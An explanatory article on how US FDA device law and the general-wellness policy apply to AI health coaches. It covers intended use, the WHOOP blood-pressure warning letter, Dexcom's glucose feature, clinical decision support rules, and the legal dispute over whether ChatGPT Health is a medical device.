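# How the Line Between Wellness Products and Medical Devices Shapes Safety Testing of AI Health Coaches

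## What AI health coaches are and how US law sorts them

An AI health coach is conversational software that gives a person individual advice about health or habits. People ask it how to sleep better, what to eat before a long run, why their resting heart rate went up, or what a line on a blood test means. Current coaches generally run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Many also use readings from a watch or entries from a medical record.

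In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which by law include some software. The legal duties of an AI health coach's maker depend mainly on whether the coach is a device. If it is, and the FDA enforces the rules, the maker may have to show the agency evidence before release and must report deaths and serious injuries afterwards. The FDA does not intend to examine a coach as a device if it is a general wellness product, meaning that it is low-risk and intended only to support a healthy lifestyle. Two coaches with similar models that answer similar questions can therefore face very different amounts of outside scrutiny.

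### What goes in and what comes out

The basic input to an AI health coach is a question in plain words. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, gathered 1,370 such questions from Google Search, Google's chatbot Gemini, a forum for owners of Fitbit fitness trackers and a trial coach, and found four kinds. Some people wanted general facts ("How long is strep contagious?"). Some asked about their own data, such as how their step count had affected their heart rate, and some wanted advice, such as when to go to bed for a better sleep score. Others described symptoms, such as an itchy throat and trouble swallowing, and asked what might be going on. That last kind is a question for a doctor, but users type it into the same text box as the rest. The team built a research prototype to answer all four kinds and wrote that it was "intentionally blurring the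 lines between consumer wellness and clinical knowledge domains". They added that it was not a plan for any product.

The rest of the input is data about the user. The trial coach that Google ran until February 2025 used readings such as sleep, steps, heart rate, blood oxygen and skin temperature. The coach that Google now sells can also use nutrition, menstrual cycle tracking, location, local weather and, in the United States, medical records. Users can give it a photograph of a meal or a PDF to summarize. The inputs have become considerably more medical in little more than a year.

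AI health coaches respond mostly in text, along with charts, weekly exercise plans, summaries of records and suggestions for the next question. Some also send unprompted advice, such as a morning message to train less hard after a bad night's sleep.

### How developers build a coach

Developers build an AI health coach on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that often comes from another company. The model writes fluently and has broad medical and fitness knowledge. However, it has no access to data from a user's watch until the developer connects the watch, and it is unreliable at arithmetic over months of sensor readings, so developers add other software.

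*How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes how Google's system answers the question "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" The software checks that recent data exist, picks the relevant measurements, and compares days with exercise to days without. It then compares the result with the user's own baseline and with population figures. The model writes an answer only after these steps.

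*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial version, called Fitbit Insights explorer, handled each message. More than 13,000 people used this version. The first step identified the measurements and dates the user meant and the type of question. The developers made the model choose from a fixed list at this step so that it could not produce an ill-formed answer. Further steps fetched the data and calculated averages, personal bests and anomalies. For harder questions, an expanded version gave the model a description of the data table, its first few rows and some worked examples, and the model wrote a short program to do the calculation. This design follows a fixed sequence of steps, while *RubricsTree* (2026) describes a looser one in which the model selects what to fetch, reads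 the result, and decides whether it has enough information to reply.

The expanded version also had a memory of short, standardized notes. For example, it stored "Wow, bananas are awesome!" as "Likes bananas". It replaced old notes when new ones contradicted them and let notes expire, though it would still search expired notes to answer a question about the user's last fever. Memory makes a coach harder to test because a tester with an empty account may get different advice than a user with a year of history would.

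Two further layers, the system prompt and safety filters, control how the model's knowledge reaches the user. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer sends to the model with each message. It covers tone, length, scope and the handling of hostile or dangerous requests. Safety filters are separate checks, often smaller models, that screen the user's message or the draft reply and can block or replace it. Developers may also train the foundation model to respond differently to health questions, for instance by recommending urgent care more reliably.

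When a wellness coach declines to diagnose, the underlying model can usually still suggest possible diagnoses. Heydari and colleagues ran an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.0 models on 1,511 descriptions of symptoms and scored the lists of possible diagnoses it produced. In a consumer product, instructions and filters restrict this ability, but they can fail, and a developer can change them overnight.

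### Three products on sale

Google Health Coach is one example of a coach from a wearables maker. It began as a preview for American Fitbit subscribers in October 2025, and Google released it worldwide in May 2026 as part of a $9.99-a-month subscription. In a footnote to the preview's announcement, Patel and Thng described it as "Not a medical device" and said its purpose was only general wellness and fitness.

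A general chatbot can also be a health coach. On July 23, 2026, OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States, including free users. Users can connect Apple Health and records from hospital systems, and ChatGPT can use that information, with permission, in any conversation. OpenAI had first tried a separate health area, but more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside it, according to the company's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The same announcement says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. When OpenAI first announced the feature in January, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, it wrote that the feature was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Its executives repeated the point at the July release, Fierce Healthcare reported.

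UpDoc, by contrast, needs a prescription. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 to help adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan set by their own clinician. Patients talk or type to a language model, but a fixed algorithm works out the dose, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. UpDoc's maker calls it the first device of its kind. Yet a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not authorized any device enabled by generative AI, meaning AI that composes new text or images. Both statements may be right, because the FDA has used that term for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, and it may not see UpDoc's conversational part that way.

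### Devices and intended use

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a medical device is a product intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, unless the Act excludes it. Applying this definition is difficult mostly because it depends on intended use, the purpose for which a maker offers a product. The FDA judges intended use from claims, design and other evidence, so a disclaimer does not always determine it. In its current wellness policy, *General Wellness* (2026), the agency accepts a claim to promote a healthy weight but rejects a claim to treat obesity, even though the same calorie counter could be sold with either claim.

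Sorting products by intended use works better for a thermometer than for a language model. In a 2024 paper for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA said that companies generally do not intend foundation models as devices, but that other companies adapt them for many purposes, some of them medical. It also acknowledged that the bounds of the intended use are hard to confirm when the limits of a model's output are uncertain. Without a clear intended use, the agency may struggle to judge how risky the product is and which requirements apply.

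### Three legal positions

Some coaching software is not a device, because the Act excludes software functions that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's examples include a program that records workouts and another that logs meals and alerts the user to unhealthy eating. Such software does not go through premarket review, the FDA's examination of a device before sale. It is also not subject to the device reporting rule (21 CFR Part 803), which requires reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

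Some other products do meet the definition of a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce requirements that still legally apply to them, a practice called enforcement discretion. This matters for wearables because the exclusion covers only software functions, and a wristband that measures pulse also includes hardware. It may also matter for a coach whose maker links it to preventing a named disease. If such a product has only a wellness purpose and carries low risk, the FDA does not intend to check whether the maker has registered it, notified the agency before sale, labelled it properly, followed the manufacturing rules or reported injuries.

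A maker may never find out which of these two positions its product occupies, because the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products even to determine whether they are devices. The agency's policy contains nine examples. The FDA says three are software outside the definition of a device, and it rejects one because its tiny needles pierce the skin. It calls the other five low-risk wellness products without saying whether they are devices. One of the five is an app that reminds people to stay out of strong sun and mentions skin cancer.

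Congress would have to amend the Act to bring excluded software back under device law, while the FDA could end its own policy of not enforcing device requirements by revising a nonbinding guidance document. Neither the exclusion nor the FDA's policy is an endorsement of a product, and the FDA states that falling under its wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

UpDoc is in the remaining position, active oversight. The FDA enforces the requirements that apply to the device both before and after it goes on sale, and some later software changes need a new submission.

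One product can fall into more than one of these categories. Dexcom sells glucose sensors, which are medical devices, and in 2024 it added a generative AI feature that turns the readings into wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no premarket submission. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, has since described a similar arrangement as potentially acceptable, in which software gives wellness advice based on glucose measurements from a separate medical device.

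### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers the simplest devices, such as elastic bandages. They must meet general requirements like registration, but most need no premarket review. Class II devices, such as UpDoc, carry moderate risk and may have to meet special requirements written for their type. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, sustain life or could do serious harm. A Class I device does not automatically count as "low risk" under the wellness policy, which applies a separate test.

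There are three main routes through premarket review:

- 510(k) clearance is the usual route for Class II. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold, so the evidence depends heavily on the comparison it picks.
- De Novo classification is for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk that has no such predecessor. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category, and later makers can cite the device in their own 510(k) submissions.
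- Premarket approval is the route for most Class III devices. The maker must provide valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies, that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

### How the wellness policy developed

The FDA's wellness policy predates the current generation of chatbots. The agency issued a draft in 2015 and a final version in 2016. Both relied on enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA would leave low-risk wellness products alone whether or not they were devices. On December 13, 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a device, so the FDA could no longer regulate that software as one. The FDA revised its guidance to match in September 2019.

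The latest revision dates from January 6, 2026. Henry Roberts, a digital health specialist at the FDA, told an industry town hall that the basic tenets had not changed. The additions concern sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure without piercing the skin, and notifications that suggest seeing a health professional. None of the nine examples in the revised text is a program that holds a conversation.

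In August 2026, the FDA published a separate discussion paper on generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper concerns products that are already devices and sets no policy. Three questions remain for coaches on both sides of the line. What does each legal position require a maker to test, document and report? Do conversational coaches avoid review because their makers offer them for wellness? What testing would fill the gap when no regulator reviews a coach before its public release?

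## How a coach is classed as a wellness product or a medical device

The maker of an AI health coach usually decides for itself how to class its product, by comparing it with the Act and the FDA's guidance. It can ask the agency for advice, but doesn't have to. Companies with nearly identical software for passing patients' readings to a clinician, for example, may disagree about whether they are selling a device, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026). The firm also warns that a product can become a device when an update adds a feature that predicts risk or suggests a diagnosis.

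The maker first checks whether the Act excludes the software from the definition of a device. If it does not, the maker checks whether the FDA's wellness policy covers the product, which depends on what the maker claims and how risky the product is. Software that fails both checks may still qualify for a separate non-enforcement policy. The maker has to repeat these checks for each function, so functions of the same coach may be classed differently.

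### The exclusion for lifestyle software

The exclusion in section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Act has two conditions. The function's purpose must be to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle, and that purpose must be unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease. Advice to go to bed earlier to feel rested meets both conditions, but the same advice given to prevent diabetes meets only the first, because its purpose is to prevent a disease.

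The exclusion covers advice as well as record-keeping. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes meal planners, calorie counters and programs that make dietary suggestions. A coach that tells a healthy user to eat more vegetables therefore has a strong case for exclusion. The Act does not distinguish between a fixed reminder and a conversation.

A product may combine an excluded function with a device function. The FDA cannot regulate the excluded function, but it may consider how that function affects the device function when reviewing the latter. For example, if an app recommends bedtimes and calculates insulin doses, the FDA reviews the dose calculator and can consider whether the bedtime advice could interfere with it.

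Congress allowed the FDA to bring some excluded software back under device law if the agency finds that using it is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The FDA must publish its evidence, take comments for at least 30 days and issue a final order. This procedure covers software for patient records, displays of test results and decision support for professionals, but not lifestyle software. Another clause preserves the FDA's authority over any software that meets the criteria for Class III, but a program that recommends bedtimes is unlikely to meet them.

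The law requires a public report every two years on the risks and benefits of excluded software. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) found more benefits than risks. Its evidence ended in July 2024, before Google Health Coach or Health in ChatGPT appeared. Some of it came from adverse event reports, which makers of excluded software don't have to file. In *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions* (July 2026), the FDA asked for comments to inform the next report.

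### What a maker may claim

The wellness policy matters most for products that the Act does not exclude. Its two factors are a purpose limited to general wellness and a low risk to users and other people.

The FDA accepts two categories of wellness claim. Claims in the first don't refer to disease and concern weight, fitness, relaxation and stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function. A maker may claim that its product tracks sleep trends, improves concentration or enhances the flow of qi, but not that it treats an eating disorder or diagnoses autism. "Helps you manage stress" is therefore a wellness claim, while "helps treat your anxiety disorder" is a device claim.

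Claims in the second category do mention a disease, but only in connection with a healthy lifestyle. The maker may claim that a lifestyle choice "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic disease or "may help living well with" one. The link must be generally accepted, with support in peer-reviewed publications or official statements from professional organizations. The FDA's examples include software that teaches breathing techniques to people with migraine, and a product that encourages sleep, a balanced diet and a healthy weight for people living with type 2 diabetes.

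The FDA's *Step 3*, a page of its online questionnaire for software makers, asks whether the maker expresses the link in one of those two phrases and treats any other statement as outside the policy. A maker can easily follow this rule in an app store listing, but a language model generates new sentences for each user, and its reply to someone with diabetes might be that an evening walk "will bring your blood sugar down". The policy requires user-facing claims to match the stated intended use, but it does not explain whether a sentence generated for one user in one conversation counts as a claim.

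### Three questions about risk

To decide whether a product is low-risk, the maker answers three questions:

1. Is it invasive, meaning that it pierces the skin or mucous membranes?
2. Is it implanted?
3. Does it involve "an intervention or technology that may pose a risk" to people's safety without specific regulatory controls, as lasers and radiation do?

Answering yes to any of these questions takes the product outside the policy. The FDA's examples of excluded products are tanning lamps, implants, a skin laser, a device that stimulates the nervous system to improve memory, and a fitness product that relies on blood drawn from a vein. The dangers it lists are physical, such as burns, infection and ruptured implants.

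A chatbot on a phone is neither invasive nor implanted, so only the third question could apply to it. A coach might tell a user with chest tightness to try a breathing exercise and go to bed. The question's wording allows advice to count as an "intervention", and this advice clearly could pose a risk.

The rest of the policy makes it less likely. A summary of the test at the end leaves out the word "intervention" and mentions only hazardous technology, as does the online questionnaire. In its example of a program that records workouts, the policy recognizes inaccurate information as a risk but still treats the program as low-risk "in the absence of disease or medical condition claims". On that reasoning, a coach's risk level also depends largely on the claims made for it, and nobody separately examines whether its advice could hurt someone.

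The FDA also tells makers to consider whether it actively regulates products of the same type. This comparison can catch some dangerous advice. For example, the agency regulates software that calculates insulin doses for patients, so a coach that did the same would not be low-risk. The comparison is less useful for open-ended conversation, which has few regulated equivalents.

### Products that estimate blood pressure and similar values

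The January 2026 revision added conditions for products that use non-invasive sensing, such as a light shone into the skin, to estimate values like blood pressure, blood oxygen, glucose or heart rate variability. Such a product may be a general wellness product if its readings serve only wellness purposes and it meets these conditions:

- It is non-invasive and not implanted.
- It does not involve an intervention or technology that may pose a safety risk without specific controls.
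- Its maker does not intend it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, prevent or treat a disease.
- Its maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorized.
- It has no claims, functions or outputs that prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management.
- It shows no values that mimic clinical ones, unless the maker has validated them. The FDA sets no specific requirements for the validation.

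Within these limits, a product may show numbers, ranges and trends and relate them to sleep, activity, stress or recovery. The FDA's new examples include a wristband that reports blood pressure alongside sleep and pulse, and a wearable for elite athletes that estimates electrolyte balance, lactate and hemoglobin.

The policy also disqualifies a product if its labelling, advertising, interface or functions refer to a specific disease, clinical condition or diagnostic threshold. The same applies if they include alerts that recommend specific clinical action, give guidance on treatment, claim clinical accuracy or "medical grade" quality, or state that the product is for diagnosing, screening, monitoring or managing a disease. The product may still notify users that a visit to a health professional may be helpful, subject to limits on the wording.

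The ban on naming diseases is compatible with the second category of claims, which names them, because the two apply to different products. At the FDA's town hall on the revised policy, the agency's Aneesh Deoras said that wellness products that refer to diseases "do not perform non-invasive sensing of physiologic parameters", according to the FDA's transcript. Under the wellness policy, the maker of a wristband may therefore estimate blood pressure or claim that the product helps people live well with high blood pressure, but not both.

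That answer creates a problem for coaches on ordinary watches, many of which measure heart rate variability or blood oxygen. The coach could not mention diabetes, even in the approved wording, if the FDA judges the watch and the coach as one product, but it might be able to if the FDA judges them as separate functions. The Act's exclusion applies to individual functions, but the wellness policy mostly refers to products and does not settle whether the two should be judged together.

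### The WHOOP case

Six months before it added these conditions, the FDA had taken almost the opposite view of a wristband that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP, an American fitness wristband company, offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After the user calibrated it once with an ordinary cuff, it gave an estimate each morning based on heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP said it had trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings, according to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

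FDA officials met with WHOOP twice in May 2025. WHOOP argued that the feature was not meant to diagnose or treat anything, and that section 520(o)(1)(B) excluded it from the definition of a device in any case. In public, the company compared the feature to tracking breathing rate or heart rate variability, which wearables commonly do without clearance.

The agency rejected both arguments in a warning letter dated July 14, 2025, FDA's *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). It mainly argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker writes about it. It also cited the feature's display of readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and WHOOP's description of its products as "delivering medical-grade health & performance insights". The FDA had previously cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though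 their labels did not mention diagnosis. The agency wrote that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh this evidence, and that some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

The FDA added that the feature would fall outside the wellness policy even if it were intended for wellness, because estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function". The agency reasoned that a falsely low reading might reassure a person with hypertension, and that a doctor who then measured a high value might blame nerves at the clinic. Treatment could then be delayed or missed, and the patient could have a stroke, a heart attack or kidney failure. The letter did not allege that WHOOP's readings were inaccurate.

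In *Blood Pressure Rising*, a post on a law firm's blog, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called the FDA's approach aggressive. They also noted that it came less than a month after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a congressional committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables.

WHOOP kept the feature available. In January 2026, the FDA revised its policy to accept a wrist-worn product with validated blood pressure values as low-risk, and on June 17 it closed the case. Its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), cited the updated policy and changes WHOOP had made to the feature and its labelling, but did not describe those changes. The FDA wrote that it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified", and that the letter did not apply to other products or later modifications.

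WHOOP got the practical result it wanted because the FDA declined to enforce the rules, but the agency never accepted WHOOP's argument that the feature was outside the definition of a device.

The case also bears on whether bad advice can count as a risk. In 2025 the FDA treated false reassurance as a safety hazard, and the same reasoning would apply to a coach that wrongly tells a user not to worry about a symptom. But the agency has since decided that validation and limits on claims are enough to make blood pressure estimates low-risk, even though a falsely low reading is as dangerous as it was then. A maker could argue that similar limits are enough for a coach.

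### Dexcom and glucose readings

A coach can also use measurements from a separate device. Deoras said at the town hall that continuous glucose monitors with tiny needles cannot be low-risk wellness products because they are invasive. Software that only uses such a monitor's readings for wellness advice can still be a low-risk wellness product, because it does not pierce the skin.

Dexcom's generative AI feature appears to fit that description. It works with Stelo, an over-the-counter glucose sensor that the FDA cleared for adults who do not use insulin. Dexcom (2024) announced that the feature would use Google's Gemini models to personalize the app's weekly summary, with tips on diet, exercise and sleep based on the user's glucose, activity and sleep data. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the feature did not provide medical advice and that the company was seeking input from the FDA.

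The FDA's *Step 7*, a later page of the online questionnaire, seems to conflict with this, because it describes software that connects to a medical device to analyze the device's data as a likely focus of oversight. The order of the questionnaire may explain the difference. A maker reaches this page only if earlier steps have not already classified the software, and the maker of a function with a purely wellness purpose should have exited at the third step.

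A harder objection comes from the WHOOP letter. If a blood pressure estimate is inherently associated with hypertension, a glucose reading is surely associated with diabetes, and Stelo, according to its own label, helps detect low and high glucose levels. Dexcom's view that the feature needed no premarket submission is easier to defend after the 2026 revision than it was in 2024, but it depends on what the tips contain. A suggestion to walk after lunch because glucose tends to rise then can qualify as wellness advice, whereas a message that the readings look like prediabetes names a condition and interprets the data medically.

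Dexcom has since announced that a related AI-powered glucose program, which gives information to health professionals as well as users, would be the first to join TEMPO, an FDA pilot for digital devices that help manage chronic disease. According to MedTech Dive, companies in the pilot are exempt from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. Both products turn glucose, activity and sleep data into personal advice, but the earlier one is for general wellness and this one is for managing disease.

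### Why the exclusion for clinical decision support does not help

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. At first sight it might seem to cover a coach that explains test results or suggests treatments. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

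1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from systems that take measurements for medical purposes.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

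A coach for consumers fails the third condition because its user is not a professional, and it cannot meet the fourth either. Congress excluded software that meets these conditions on the assumption that a trained person would check its reasoning before acting, which a patient at home usually cannot do. The FDA's guidance states that software which gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Software that shows the same list of treatment options could therefore be excluded when its user is a doctor but count as a device when its user is a patient.

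Coaches that use wearable data may also fail the first condition. The FDA treats a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. Data from an activity tracker sold only for fitness are different, because the agency does not consider the tracker a medical device.

### Device software that the FDA leaves alone

Under a policy separate from its wellness policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce requirements for software that coaches people with conditions such as diabetes, hypertension or obesity, if the software gives no specific treatment or treatment suggestions. The software may promote exercise and good nutrition, help with salt intake, or remind patients to take medication on an existing schedule.

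The FDA's list of examples includes programs that track trends in blood pressure, offer eating advice to people with prediabetes, or explain interactions between drugs. It also includes software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to produce a list of possible conditions and advice on when to consult a professional. A conversational coach may do much the same with an open question. But the FDA wrote its examples for checklists and questionnaires, whose questions and results a developer can fix in advance.

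This policy does not cover software functions that analyze an individual patient's data and produce a specific output or directive for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA says it is likely to focus its oversight on these functions.

### Four answers from one coach

Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes wears a wristband that includes an AI health coach. One evening she asks it about her sleep, her diabetes, her blood pressure and her insulin.

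The coach tells her that she sleeps better when she is in bed by half past ten, and suggests doing that all week. This encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, so section 520(o)(1)(B) excludes the function from the definition of a device. Her diabetes does not change this, because the advice is unrelated to it. If the maker offered the same advice as a treatment for insomnia, it would be a device function.

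Next she asks what else she can do about her diabetes. The coach replies that regular walks, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with the disease. The exclusion no longer applies, but the function probably falls under the wellness policy, because the reply fits the second category of wellness claims and the link between walking and living well with diabetes is well accepted. The wristband's sensors could be a problem, given what Deoras said about products that both sense and mention diseases. In that case, the maker could turn to the separate policy on coaching patients, which also allows this kind of encouragement. Neither policy would cover advice to replace one of her tablets with a daily walk, because that is a treatment suggestion.

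How the blood pressure answer is classed depends on where the number came from and what the coach does with it. If the wristband estimated it with validated sensing, the coach may tell her that the figure is higher than usual for her and that she has slept badly this week. If the coach says she has hypertension, it is diagnosing a disease, and the function is likely to face active oversight. If she typed in a reading from her own cuff, the coach may record it and show the trend under the policy for low-risk device software, but it may not use the reading to diagnose her.

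Finally, she asks how much insulin to take before dinner. A coach that calculates the dose from her meal, her glucose and her planned exercise is a device that the FDA actively oversees. In its guidance on decision support, the FDA gives almost exactly this example and points out that the software is for a patient and supports a time-critical decision. UpDoc, the prescription insulin coach, went through premarket review for this kind of function. A reminder to take a dose her doctor has already set would fall under the non-enforcement policy.

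The maker may have planned for only the first two answers, but a general language model can attempt all four. The last two may change the product's legal position, depending on whether the FDA considers them part of the product's intended use.

### Which requirements apply

The table below compares the three legal positions. Its middle column follows the wellness policy, the more explicit of the two non-enforcement policies. Under *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, the FDA will not expect makers of other low-risk device software to apply for premarket review or to register and list their products.

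The last row covers the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household and consumer goods. Its authority generally excludes medical devices, even when the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules on them. A product in the middle column may therefore get little attention from either agency.

| Requirement | Software outside the device definition | Low-risk device under the wellness policy | Device under active oversight |
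|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and listing (21 CFR Part 807) | Does not apply | Unenforced | Enforced |
| Premarket review | Does not apply | Unenforced | Enforced, unless the device type is exempt |
| Device labelling rules (Part 801) | Do not apply | Unenforced | Enforced |
| Manufacturing quality rules (Part 820) | Do not apply | Unenforced | Enforced, with exemptions for some device types |
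| Device reporting rule (Part 803) | Does not apply | Unenforced | Enforced |
| Device cybersecurity requirements | Do not apply | Unenforced | Enforced for devices they cover |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority over consumer products | May apply | Generally does not apply | Generally does not apply |

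## Whether wellness framing lets conversational assistants avoid review

A calorie counter cannot diagnose sleep apnea, whatever its user types. Its features limit it to roughly the purpose its maker had in mind, so a regulator can usually determine its intended use from those features and the maker's claims. A coach built on a large language model has no such limits. Its maker may offer it for sleep and fitness, but users can ask for help with other things, and the model will attempt most of them. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, describes such products as giving "unbounded outputs for a set of inputs". The FDA therefore has to apply a test based on a product's stated purpose even when people use the product for many other purposes.

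### How a conversation crosses the line

Suppose a man uses an AI health coach marketed for sleep and fitness. He writes that he is tired every afternoon despite spending eight hours in bed. The coach checks his watch data and suggests a fixed bedtime and no alcohol after dinner. This is lifestyle advice unrelated to disease, so the Act excludes it from the definition of a device.

Next he mentions that his wife says he snores loudly and sometimes stops breathing. The coach replies, "That is worth raising with a doctor." This is probably still acceptable for a wellness product, because the FDA's wellness policy allows such products to suggest seeing a professional.

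Suppose a man who would rather not wait for an appointment asks an AI health coach what could be causing his snoring, pauses in breathing and daytime tiredness. The coach answers that these can come from sleep apnea, a blocked nose or an underactive thyroid. This reply goes beyond wellness advice because it links his symptoms to diseases, which is a step in diagnosis. The FDA might still choose not to enforce device requirements, since its examples of low-risk device software include symptom checklists that produce a list of possible conditions. The maker would then be relying on the FDA's discretion rather than on the exclusion for wellness software in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

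Then he asks which of the three it is. The coach replies, "Your overnight oxygen readings fit moderate sleep apnea," and tells him to treat it by losing ten kilograms and sleeping on his side. The coach has now made a specific diagnosis from his data and recommended treatment, and the FDA has said it is likely to focus its oversight on functions of that kind. Advice to lose weight would have been ordinary wellness advice in the first reply.

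The man got a diagnosis in four messages, though the maker had not advertised that use. But the maker chose the model, wrote its instructions and gave it access to the oxygen readings. Whether the diagnosis was part of the product's intended use depends on how much those choices count.

### What counts as evidence of intended use

The regulation 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), currently defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. "Objective" means that the FDA looks at outward evidence and does not have to find out what executives privately wanted. It may infer intent from the company's statements and advertising, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The regulation formally explains a phrase in the labelling rules, but the FDA also cites it when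 deciding whether a product is a device.

If a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it has neither labelled nor advertised, the FDA may also treat that knowledge as evidence of intent. The agency limited this in a 2021 rule, under which it will not find a new intended use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers were using or prescribing a device for that use. In its analysis of the rule, the FDA wrote that this clarified its existing interpretation. The agency may still weigh such knowledge along with other evidence, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2022), which has argued for a narrow reading of the rule.

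The limit gives the maker of a health chatbot little protection because it applies only to devices that the FDA has authorized or exempted from premarket notification, and only to their use by health care providers. A consumer chatbot has no authorization, and its users are mostly patients. Even so, a maker's knowledge of how people use its chatbot does not necessarily make the chatbot a device on its own. The regulation allows that knowledge as evidence but does not specify how much weight it carries.

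### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI presented its health feature as help with everyday tasks, such as understanding recent test results, preparing for a doctor's appointment, planning diet and exercise, and comparing insurance options. It wrote that the feature would "support, not replace, medical care" and was not for diagnosis or treatment. A spokesperson told the trade outlet Healthcare Dive that more than 260 doctors had helped create HealthBench, OpenAI's framework for evaluating health answers. The spokesperson also said that newer models were more likely to ask follow-up questions and direct users to a professional.

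Quincy Martin, a student fellow at a Harvard Law School health policy center, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, took the opposite view in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*. They note that one function intended for diagnosis brings a product under the FDA's authority, even if another function supports a healthy lifestyle. They argue that OpenAI's disclaimer is not decisive, because the FDA may also consider the product's design and how customers actually use it. People will ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough to save the time and cost of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI has not built in restrictions to prevent this, Martin and Peile consider the omission an intentional design choice, and therefore evidence that symptom-based diagnosis is an intended use.

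A disclaimer does not decide whether a conversational assistant is a medical device, a position the FDA took in its 2025 warning letter to WHOOP. The FDA classes software function by function, so even if interpreting a blood test is a device function, a meal suggestion in the same app may still be excluded from the definition of a device.

The weakest part of the argument is inferring intent from missing restrictions. A search engine also lets people look up a cough, and few would call it a medical device for that reason. Martin and Peile answer that ChatGPT Health, unlike a site such as WebMD, tailors its output to records the user has uploaded. That is a better argument, because OpenAI chose to build this feature. The company's advertising may also matter. According to the Australian outlet Information Age, marketing material showed users asking ChatGPT Health for ways to relieve symptoms.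 Depending on the symptom, relieving it could amount to mitigating a disease, which is one of the purposes in the legal definition of a device.

The safeguards OpenAI describes could support either side. A model that sends people to a doctor is less likely to be a substitute for one. But a company that has doctors test how its model handles health questions expects people to ask the model such questions. The test results don't affect whether the model is classified as a device, because a diagnostic tool is a device however well it performs.

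### How the replies hold up

Defenders of ChatGPT Health can argue that ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, which people also use to write code and plan holidays. This argument has some support in the FDA's briefing, where officials acknowledged that foundation models "may not themselves be medical devices". It is strong for ChatGPT as a whole but weaker for a feature that OpenAI built specifically for health. Under the regulation, a seller who intends a product for different uses from those its supplier intended must label it for those uses. By the same logic, a company that builds a coach on another firm's model cannot rely on the model developer's general purpose. OpenAI both develops the model and sells the health feature, so its general and health purposes are harder to separate, especially now that it lets ChatGPT use health records in any conversation.

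Another reply is that the product gives information and leaves treatment to doctors. This works when the product helps people prepare questions for an appointment or compare insurance plans, but less well when it explains what their own results mean. The Act's device definition excludes software that only displays test results, but not software intended to interpret them. The exclusion for decision support does not help, because it requires a professional user. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include foundation model providers, made a related point in October 2026. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* asked the FDA not to call tools "devices" if they fall outside the statutory definition. Few would disagree, but the request leaves open which tools those are.

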